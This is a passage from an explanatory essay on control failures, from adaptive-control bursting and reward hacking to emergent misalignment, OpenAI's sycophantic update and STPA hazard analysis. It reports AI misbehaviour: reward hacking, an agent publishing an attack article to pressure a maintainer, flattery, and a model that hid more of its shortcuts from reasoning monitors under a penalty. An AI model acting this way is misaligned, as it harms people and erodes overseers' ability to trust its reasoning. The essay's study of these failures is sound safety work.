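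The swings eventually correct the estimate. While the output is steady, the measurements give only the sum of 1.5 × output and *d*, so the controller cannot separate the two terms. Suppose the output swings to −0.5 while the estimate is 2.6. The model predicts a contribution of −1.3 from the process, but the actual contribution is −0.75 + 1.1 = 0.35. With the adjustment speed in Åström's example, this one large error lowers the estimate to about 2.36. The loop is stable again and the output settles, but the measurements again contain too little information to separate the two terms. The estimate starts to rise again, by about 0.004 per step as it nears 2.5.

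*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) gives the general condition for avoiding this. The signals need "persistent excitation", meaning that they vary enough in every time window of some fixed length to reveal all the unknown coefficients. If the variation is large enough compared with the disturbances, the system stays well behaved. But a controller that holds a process steady removes that variation, and few operators would want to disturb a chemical plant regularly just so its controller can estimate the coefficients.

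Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that arbitrarily small disturbances can cause bursts in a wide class of estimation algorithms when the signals are uninformative, so making the disturbances smaller is not a reliable cure either. The worst-case size of a burst depends on the size of the signals and on how far the estimate can stray, so engineers can limit bursts by restricting the estimate to a plausible range. They can also add a dead zone, which stops the adjustment while the error is small. A dead zone does not protect against bursts if the process changes during a calm period because, as Tsakalis puts it, the estimator is then "blind" to the change.

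Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, cite bursting as evidence that added complexity tends to add risk, and write that designers had no way of predicting it. That may have been true of the first designers. *Challenges of adaptive control*, a later review, lists bursting among the problems engineers now understand and can mitigate. But new designs can still have it. *MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) shows the same drift and bursts in a modern method for estimating a system's state, and prevents them by penalising estimates that move far from a fixed starting value.

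In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) considers practitioners right to distrust adaptive control, partly because a model fitted to measurements is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. If the algorithm switches to a very different controller based on that model, the system can become unstable.

### Learning from a proxy reward

Tsakalis attributes bursting to the algorithms minimising the prediction error, which can be close to zero even when the estimate is badly wrong. The prediction error is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity optimised in place of the real goal.

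Reinforcement learning also depends on a measurable score. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that selects an action in each situation, to increase the total reward. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they use a proxy reward that approximates it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well on the proxy by doing something its designers did not want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases in which the reward itself is flawed from cases in which the training environment has a bug or a missing constraint, and notes that the boundary is fuzzy.

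Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how reward hacking changes as the learner becomes more capable. They used four simulated tasks: driving some of the cars in traffic, setting restrictions in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks, trained neural networks of different sizes on each, and scored the results with a "true" reward that the networks never received.

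| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger networks get a lower true reward? | Was the drop sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalty for harm to health too small | No | No |
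| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost to the patient | Yes | No |

In the best-known case, networks controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded average speed instead. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the highway. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the highway traffic never slowed down.

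In an invented example, 20 cars are on a three-kilometre stretch of highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 21 travel at 27 metres per second and take 111 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 30 metres per second and take 100 seconds. Stopping raises the proxy, average speed, from 27 to 28.6 metres per second, even though one car is standing still. The average commute is also shorter at first, but after the stopped car has waited about five and a half minutes, the average is longer than if it had merged, and it keeps growing as the car waits.

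### Sudden drops in true reward

Pan and colleagues call the sudden drops phase transitions. On the merging task, true reward fell sharply at the network size where the cars switched from merging to stopping. A car either joins the highway or stays on the ramp, so there is little intermediate behaviour to warn a tester of the problem. Results from smaller networks would have suggested that the proxy was safe.

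The researchers also varied kinds of capability other than network size. When the traffic networks had finer control over acceleration, their proxy reward stayed about the same but their true reward fell. In Riverraid, longer training eventually lowered the true reward, although increasing network size had not. The number of harmful proxies therefore depends on which kind of capability the researchers vary.

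The count also depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions before many infections were visible, and kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average. They count this as a failure because such restrictions may be unpopular, but many health officials would be pleased with the result. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the treatment costs more overall if preventing one visit takes more than about 4,200 extra units. A patient who can afford the insulin might still prefer that treatment. The merging task is a more convincing example of failure because nobody wants a car stuck on a ramp.

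Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a small network that people had judged acceptable. They measured how often each of three detectors scored a problematic policy higher than an acceptable one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On the merging task, two detectors did so 53% and 55% of the time, and the third did so 71% of the time. The third reached 88% on the pandemic task but did little better than chance on another traffic task.

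Such thresholds also seem to occur outside these simulators. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports one for language models that write code.

### Staying close to known behaviour

A flawed proxy can look sound before it is optimised. In most of Pan and colleagues' tasks, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, yet optimising the proxy could still do harm. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain in *Correlated Proxies* that a designer picks a proxy that tracks the true goal under some ordinary behaviour, which the paper calls the base policy. When people drive normally, for example, faster traffic means shorter commutes. Cars that refuse to merge are rare in normal driving, so they hardly affect the correlation.

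Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define reward hacking as occurring when optimising a correlated proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy gets. To counter this, they subtract a penalty from the reward when the new policy reaches different situations from the base policy. This gave a higher true reward than optimising the proxy alone in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and insulin treatment, and in an experiment with language models.

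Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that would still fit the known correlation. Let *r* be the correlation, *g* the gain in proxy reward over the base policy, and *D* a measure of how far the new policy departs from it (the chi-squared divergence). With rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that:

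gain in true reward ≥ *r* × *g* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*D* − *g*²)

If the correlation is 0.8, a policy that gains 1 on the proxy with a departure of 2 is certain to gain at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 in true reward. Another policy gains 2 on the proxy with a departure of 20. Its lower limit is 1.6 − 2.4 = −0.8, so it could be worse than the base policy despite having twice the proxy gain of the first.

In five simulated environments, the new method did better in the worst case than the one Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. A weakness of both methods is that the designer has to estimate the correlation without being able to measure the true reward. The guarantee also covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes reaches. Outside them, the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward could be. Anderson similarly pointed out that a model fitted under one controller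 may be misleading under another.

### When an incomplete objective does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved under what conditions optimising an incomplete objective must eventually do harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world. They make the following assumptions:

- More of any attribute is always better, and the person's overall value changes continuously with each.
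- The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point, raising one means lowering another.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The controller maximises a fixed proxy that includes only some of the attributes. It is free to change the rest, and it continues until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the controller could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

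Suppose a traffic-light controller divides 10 units of green time between a main road, which gets *a*, and the side streets, which get *b*. Both benefit most from their first units, so the true value is √*a* + √*b*. The controller starts at *a* = 2 and maximises only *a*.

| Main road (*a*) | Side streets (*b*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

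The controller improves traffic when it can move at most three of the eight units of green time, but when it can move all eight, the side streets get no green time and traffic is worse than before. The proxy is the same, and the harm comes from giving the controller more authority. An engineer who tested it with the three-unit limit would have seen only improvement.

The loss in this example is limited because *b* cannot go below zero. The second theorem covers cases without such a limit, where the true value will fall below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than that level. This is typically true when each further unit of an attribute adds less value or takes more resources. Second, at least one missing attribute must have a low enough minimum. A company's cash balance, for example, can fall far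 below zero.

The assumption about resources is the most questionable. It makes every attribute compete with every other, but a controller cannot harm attributes it has no means of changing. An insulin pump, for example, cannot change traffic signals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly prove that the proxy does no harm if it correctly values the attributes it includes and the controller holds all the others constant. They admit that this is hard to achieve without a full list of them. In the traffic-light example, holding the others constant would also prevent any improvement, because the main road can gain green time only by taking it from the side streets.

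The paper's other remedy is to update the proxy regularly. The person checks which attributes currently matter most, puts those in the proxy, and stops the controller when no choice of proxy would help. This works if the controller wastes no resources and moves only a short distance between checks. If the person checks the traffic lights each time the controller has moved two units, the controller stops at *a* = 6, with a value of 4.45. If it moves eight units between checks, the first check comes too late. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places the paper among proposals for limiting how strongly a system optimises.

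### Several controllers with local goals

A proxy can also leave out the other controllers. In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) trace emergent behaviour to the step in which designers divide a system's global goal into local goals for its members. Each local goal only approximates a share of the global one. They define emergence as every member meeting its local goal while the system misses the global one.

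Altmann and colleagues illustrate this with two agents on a grid. Each agent loses one point per step and gains 50 per target reached, and neither takes the other into account. In one layout, the agents must pass through the same door in opposite directions. Both take the shortest route from the same distance, so they arrive together and block each other permanently. In another layout, one agent heads for a coin that the other is closer to. It arrives too late, and the same happens with the next coin, so it keeps following the other agent without collecting anything. The problems appeared both with agents that planned their routes and with agents that had each been trained alone by reinforcement learning.

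The blocked door is a deadlock, like the one in the seat-reservation system. The definition is useful because it identifies things the engineer can change, such as the rewards or what each agent can observe. Altmann and colleagues recommend adjusting these when designing all the agents together is impractical, for instance because they come from different vendors. The definition's weakness is that it assumes the designer has an accurate global goal. In the merging task, for example, the main problem was that the network was given the wrong goal.

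### From simulations to real plants

Pan and colleagues' experiments show that a more capable learner can do worse by its designers' standards, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers wrote the flawed proxies on purpose, yet four of the nine did no harm as the networks grew. Some of the networks had as few as four units in a layer, so the sizes at which behaviour changed mean little for other systems. The Laidlaw and Liu teams reused several of the same simulators, so their results are less independent than they appear.

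Simulators also contain errors that a learner can exploit. Some of the Riverraid networks found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on, which earned a high reward for surviving without shooting. That trick would be useless in a real aircraft, but real plants have their own quirks, and a simulator that leaves them out can't show whether a learner would exploit them. Learned controllers can still work well on real roads, and one improved traffic flow in the Interstate 24 test.

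Google's data-centre cooling is a well-known example of a learned controller in a working plant. Google and its sister company DeepMind first used neural networks to recommend settings to the operators. In 2018 they announced that the software was applying the settings itself. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose the actions that would use the least energy within safety limits. According to the companies, the savings rose from 12% to about 30% in roughly nine months. In 2022 they reported savings of about 9% and 13% from trials with the equipment maker Trane Technologies at two other facilities.

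The companies restricted the data-centre controller in several ways. The software discarded actions whose effects it could not predict confidently. It checked the remaining actions against the operators' limits, and the plant's own control system then checked them again. Operators could return to the old rules at any time. The companies also kept the controller within a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. Discarding uncertain actions has much the same effect as Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, because predictions are usually least certain in situations the plant has rarely been in.

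The savings figures come from the companies that built the controllers. They measure only energy use, which the controllers minimise, so they do not show effects on anything outside the objective, such as wear on pumps. The first theorem suggests that if running warmer saves energy, the software will tend to hold the temperature near the highest value the operators allow, even if they meant that value only for rare emergencies. Operators who used to stay well below the limit out of habit would have to lower the limit to keep that margin.

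## Narrow training changes in language models

Google's cooling software could change only a plant's settings, within limits that operators had written. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can control much more, because companies now let these models run programs, edit files and send messages. A model used this way reads the result of each action before it chooses the next, so it is a controller in a feedback loop. Anthropic (2026) describes an incident in which a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code contribution. The agent then published an article attacking him to pressure him into changing his mind.

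A language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Waymo could change how its cars predicted traffic without changing the priority rule, but a language model has no separate component for Python, medical questions or politeness, so an update aimed at one changes parameters that also affect the others.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. Instead, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

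OpenAI gave a fuller account three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains the model partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Each signal is a proxy objective, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of users, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company had also seen memory increase flattery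 in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Changes that pass individually can fail together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, while each new signal scores the flattering answer 4 points higher and takes 15% of the total weight from the primary signal.

| New signals added | Weight of the primary signal | Frank answer's lead |
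|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 85% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 55% | −0.7 |

If an engineer tests each of the three signals alone, the result is always the second row, where the frank answer scores higher than the flattering one. With all three signals together, training starts to reward flattery. The example is simpler than the real update. OpenAI names only one new reward signal, so the other changes must have acted in some other way.

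OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The company's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so this case differs from Rushby's, in which nobody wrote the requirement down.

OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because it measured much the same thing, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both. A short trial also can't show whether people still value the flattery a month later, and OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

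Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good metrics and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong. Its staff monitored users' reactions over the first weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as they wanted. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even if user trials look good.

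The programmer Willison (2025) found the first account thin but compared the second to a good post-mortem of an outage. But the second account is less definite about the cause than Cloudflare's, which traced its outage to one database query. OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI could have separated the changes' effects by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, but it describes no such experiment.

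### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025) tested a much narrower change. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, that is, trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that had a security flaw. The users in the examples had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them.

The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. It also answered questions unrelated to programming by praising Nazis, giving dangerous medical advice and expressing a wish to take over the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers want.

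The often-quoted 20% rate of misbehaviour is for eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). The lower figure is the better guide to how far the misbehaviour spread.

A control model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. A second control, trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes, did not become misaligned on the same questions either. Insecure code alone therefore did not seem to be enough to cause the effect, which seemed to depend on giving the code to someone who had not asked for it to be insecure.

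### The persona explanation

The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and that fine-tuning changes which of them it imitates. Suppose that a model initially writes as a helpful character 999 times in 1,000 and as a malicious one once. The helpful character slips a flaw into code 10% of the time and the malicious one 90% of the time. If fine-tuning worked like ideal statistical inference, each flawed example would multiply the odds of the malicious character by nine:

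odds of the malicious character after *n* examples = (1/999) × 9ⁿ

Its share would rise from 0.1% to 7.5% after two examples and 87% after four, and the model would also express that character's opinions on history and medicine more often. If the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, both characters comply equally often, so the examples leave their shares unchanged. Examples of secure code increase the helpful character's share. Real fine-tuning is slower and messier, and a model could also learn to write insecure code without any change of character, but the calculation reproduces the results of both controls.

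Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found more direct evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice did not cause it. They then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that splits it into features, each associated with a recognisable kind of text. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to speech by morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

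Wang and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for wrong answers. Misalignment appeared again, even though a reward is just a number, with no malicious text to copy. This suggests that the malicious character was already in the model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public parameters. They raised misalignment to as much as 62% by amplifying single features, and traced the features to web texts about villains and domination.

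Schreiber and Goldstein suggest instead that fine-tuning erodes the good behaviour a model already has. Their evidence is that the models that started out best aligned deteriorated most, but they acknowledge that these models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. An experiment by Wang and colleagues also counts against this explanation. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

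The persona explanation does not fully explain why the misbehaviour varies between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour is broad but uneven, and that the original model's internal activity on a question partly predicts how badly the fine-tuned model will answer it. Some of the pattern therefore exists before fine-tuning begins.

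### Replications and limits

Later experiments have reproduced the effect, but not in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed it in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models twice each on insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned both times, and three others did so once. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four models tested, two GPT models and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. This result is consistent with larger models being more susceptible.

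Model size matters less with other training data. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Bad advice seems to be a stronger trigger than insecure code. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but only when three-quarters of the code was insecure. Adding ordinary chat data can weaken the effect. When it made up half of the fine-tuning data in *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six small models became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%.

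Stopping the training early can also help. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models to write insecure code, tested them every few steps, and found that misalignment usually appeared after a model had nearly mastered the task. In one run, the largest model had learned 93% of the task after 8 of 40 steps and was still as well aligned as its secure-code counterpart. In five of the seven affected runs, they could stop before misalignment appeared and keep at least 90% of the task performance. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable product of overtraining. A developer who knew about flaws in the code would remove them from the data, so early stopping is more useful when nobody has noticed them, provided that someone tests the model's general behaviour during training.

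It is less clear how easily a developer can repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues cut misalignment to almost nothing with 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an equally quick recovery in a 14-billion-parameter model they had trained on risky financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers made the lengths similar. This does not refute the earlier result, because the model and data were different, but it is a good reason to repeat Wang and colleagues' experiment with answers of matched length.

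Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that several remedies work on the standard questions, but the model still misbehaves when a prompt resembles the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 25% on prompts that resembled the training data. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples did not reliably remove the problem either.

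The same happened with the educational control, in which GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code that users had asked for. The model was significantly misaligned on prompts that resembled those requests, so the control had removed the effect only from the questions that the original researchers asked. Dubiński and colleagues take their results as a sign that a model can learn different characters for different contexts. This is a latent interaction like the one between Waymo's two rules, and a tester who does not know what was in the training data has little idea which prompts would activate it.

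All these datasets are artificial. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the model became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

### Google's misapplied penalty

Developers also try to train bad behaviour out of models, and this can go wrong too. They often target reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to a good score. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes*, a French news report, gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

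Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

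If those features track the number of shortcuts, the figures can be combined as follows:

| For every 100 shortcuts at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, shortcuts the model did not mention roughly quadrupled. Those it did mention fell by only about 10%, far less than the 61% drop in vocabulary, perhaps because the model discussed each shortcut more briefly or in other words. Anyone judging the run by counting such terms would have thought the penalty was working well.

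Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The quoted passage doesn't compare actual shortcut use between the two runs, so the 26% rise might have happened without the penalty. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

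### Where the engineering analogy holds

The three cases differ in what a careful reviewer could have found beforehand. Someone checking Google's training set-up could have seen that the penalty was in the wrong place. A security specialist could have spotted the flaws in Betley and colleagues' dataset, but would have had little reason to expect them to affect medical advice. OpenAI's update contained no obvious mistake. Each change looked good individually, but nobody had measured the balance between them.

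OpenAI's case most closely resembles the engineered ones. As with Waymo's cars, every user had a copy of the same controller, so one bad update reached them all. OpenAI also responded much as an engineer would, by quickly adding a restriction and then restoring the last version that had worked.

Repairs are harder to target in language models. Waymo could move one rule below another and keep the rest of its August release. GPT-4o had no such rule about flattery, so OpenAI withdrew the whole update, including any parts that had done no harm. Suppressing the toxic-persona feature comes closest to adjusting a single component, but Wang and colleagues, who did this, accepted that up to 10% of the answers might become incoherent.

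A language model's failures also have no natural boundary. MCAS could only move the stabiliser, so its engineers could list what a wrong movement might do. Language models also have no equivalent of the thermostat's limit at *k* = 1. Schreiber and Goldstein report that larger models are more susceptible, but they cannot say how many flawed examples a given model will tolerate.

In Google's case, the penalty also changed the evidence that developers use to check the model, whereas tuning a thermostat does not alter its thermometer. Åström's adaptive controller is a closer parallel, since its output looked better and better as the loop became less stable, but an engineer could still have tested it by disturbing the process and measuring the response. The equivalent test for a language model is to check the finished work for shortcuts, regardless of the model's stated reasoning.

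## How such failures are looked for before and after release

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days because its staff were watching how users reacted. Watching users is too slow for a fault that injures someone the first time it appears, so engineers also search for faults before a release. A hypothetical change to a hospital lift shows what each method can and cannot find.

The lift's doors used to open only after the car had stopped. To shorten each stop, the manufacturer made them start opening 0.9 seconds earlier, while the car creeps over the last few centimetres. It kept an older rule for priority calls, which staff send when they need to move a patient. If the car has not yet stopped when the call arrives, it cancels its stop and drives straight to them. The rule was harmless with the old door timing, but now a priority call in the last 0.9 seconds before the car stops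 sends it off with its doors opening.

This interaction is rare. If each lift gets one priority call a day at a random moment, the chance that the call arrives in the last 0.9 seconds of a particular stop is 0.9/86,400, or about one in 100,000.

### STPA in four steps

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, carried out before an accident happens. Many older methods focus on broken parts. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each component could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they work back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. The problem in the lift can occur without anything breaking, so a search for broken parts could easily miss it.

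System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps, applied here to the lift:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is an injury. One hazard is that the car moves away from a floor with its doors open.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The controller commands the car to drive or stop and the doors to open or close. It receives the car's position and speed and the state of the doors. Passengers and hospital staff send it calls.
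3. **List the unsafe control actions.** Analysts take each command and consider four ways it could be unsafe.
4. **Find the loss scenarios.** For each unsafe action, analysts ask why the controller might take it, or why the lift might not carry out a safe command.

The third step produces a table like this one for the command to open the doors:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
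| The controller does not give it | The car stands at a floor with a patient shut inside |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | The doors open as the car leaves to answer a priority call |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or out of order | The doors start to open while the car is still moving fast |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The doors close on a bed that is halfway through |

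The analysts find the fault by following up the second row. In the fourth step, they ask how the controller could open the doors and then drive off, and find that the priority rule treats a stop as unfinished until the car is at rest. The remedy is to let a priority call cancel a stop only while the doors are shut. A real lift would also have a separate safety device to stop a car that moves with its doors open, but Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe action even where a safeguard exists, because it may not work.

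The Mars Polar Lander accident followed a modest software change. The lander's software used sensors in the legs to detect touchdown and shut down the descent engines. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. The requirements did not mention this, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running then. The programmers later started it early to spread the processor's work more evenly, and it shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

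STPA considers the worst case and does not estimate how likely a scenario is, so the lift's one-in-100,000 fault appears in the same list as faults that would occur every day. The list can also be long. When Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, used STPA to look for gaps in its rules, it found so many potential issues that it had to prioritise them.

### Evidence that STPA works

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Independent evidence is more mixed.

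Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students analyse the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students worked in three groups of seven, and every group used the same three safety analysis methods, each on a different system.

| Method | Share of all reported safety requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
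|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements but also took the longest, which contradicts the handbook's claim about cost. The first column adds up to 100%, so either no requirement appeared under two methods or the researchers counted duplicates separately. The column therefore compares the lengths of the lists, not how many requirements each method missed. The students were also beginners, and experienced analysts might do better with any of the methods.

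*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports a more realistic trial. Experts from NASA and several aviation authorities applied STPA to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety process. The organisers then revealed problems that had occurred in service, which neither the experts nor the original teams had known about. The experts had found real flaws that the original teams had overlooked. Most of the experts also believed that STPA would have caught the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, but that opinion is weaker evidence because the crashes were already famous. Thomas and Van Houdt also had a stake in the result, since Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors.

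Google's reliability engineers describe their use of STPA in an article for the computing association USENIX. One system they analysed automatically reduces the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. Engineers had paid close attention to how it calculated new quotas, but less to the complicated usage measurements it relied on. In 2021 it received an incorrectly low usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it notified nobody. When the reduction took effect, it caused a significant outage.

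Google's engineers say that STPA has since revealed similar problems in many other systems. They found hundreds of scenarios and fixed them before they led to outages, and each analysis took some engineer-weeks. The article does not compare outage rates before and after, so it is unclear how many of those scenarios would have happened.

Other comparisons also reach different conclusions. According to *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* (2024), two studies of autonomous ships favoured STPA, while a comparison of four methods on automatic car brakes found that each had advantages and disadvantages. Several researchers recommend combining STPA with an older method.

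### The dependence on imagination

Critics can object that, whatever the method, an analyst will miss the lift's fault if they never think of a priority call arriving as the doors open. Some evidence supports this. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* found only weak to moderate stability and accuracy in the risks that STPA and two other methods predicted. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, also note low reliability in some of the methods that hospitals use, so the problem is not specific to STPA.

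Defenders reply that STPA depends less on the analyst's imagination. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe action "provably complete", so an analyst who works through all four for every command cannot overlook a whole kind. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a similar formal structure for the last step, so that reviewers can check a set of scenarios for gaps. A colleague can also spot a missing command by looking at the control structure.

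The reply is only partly convincing. The list of kinds is complete, but analysts still have to think of the situations in which a command would be unsafe, and they can miss some. If they leave priority calls out of the control structure, they can fill in every cell of the table and still miss the fault. STPA replaces one open question with many narrower ones, which makes an omission less likely and easier for someone else to spot.

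Two teams working separately can estimate how many failure scenarios they have missed. Suppose each team finds 20 scenarios, and 10 of these were found by both. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so it probably found about half of the total, which would be about 40. Together the teams have found 30, so about 10 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious scenarios and miss the obscure ones.

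### STPA applied to control over AI

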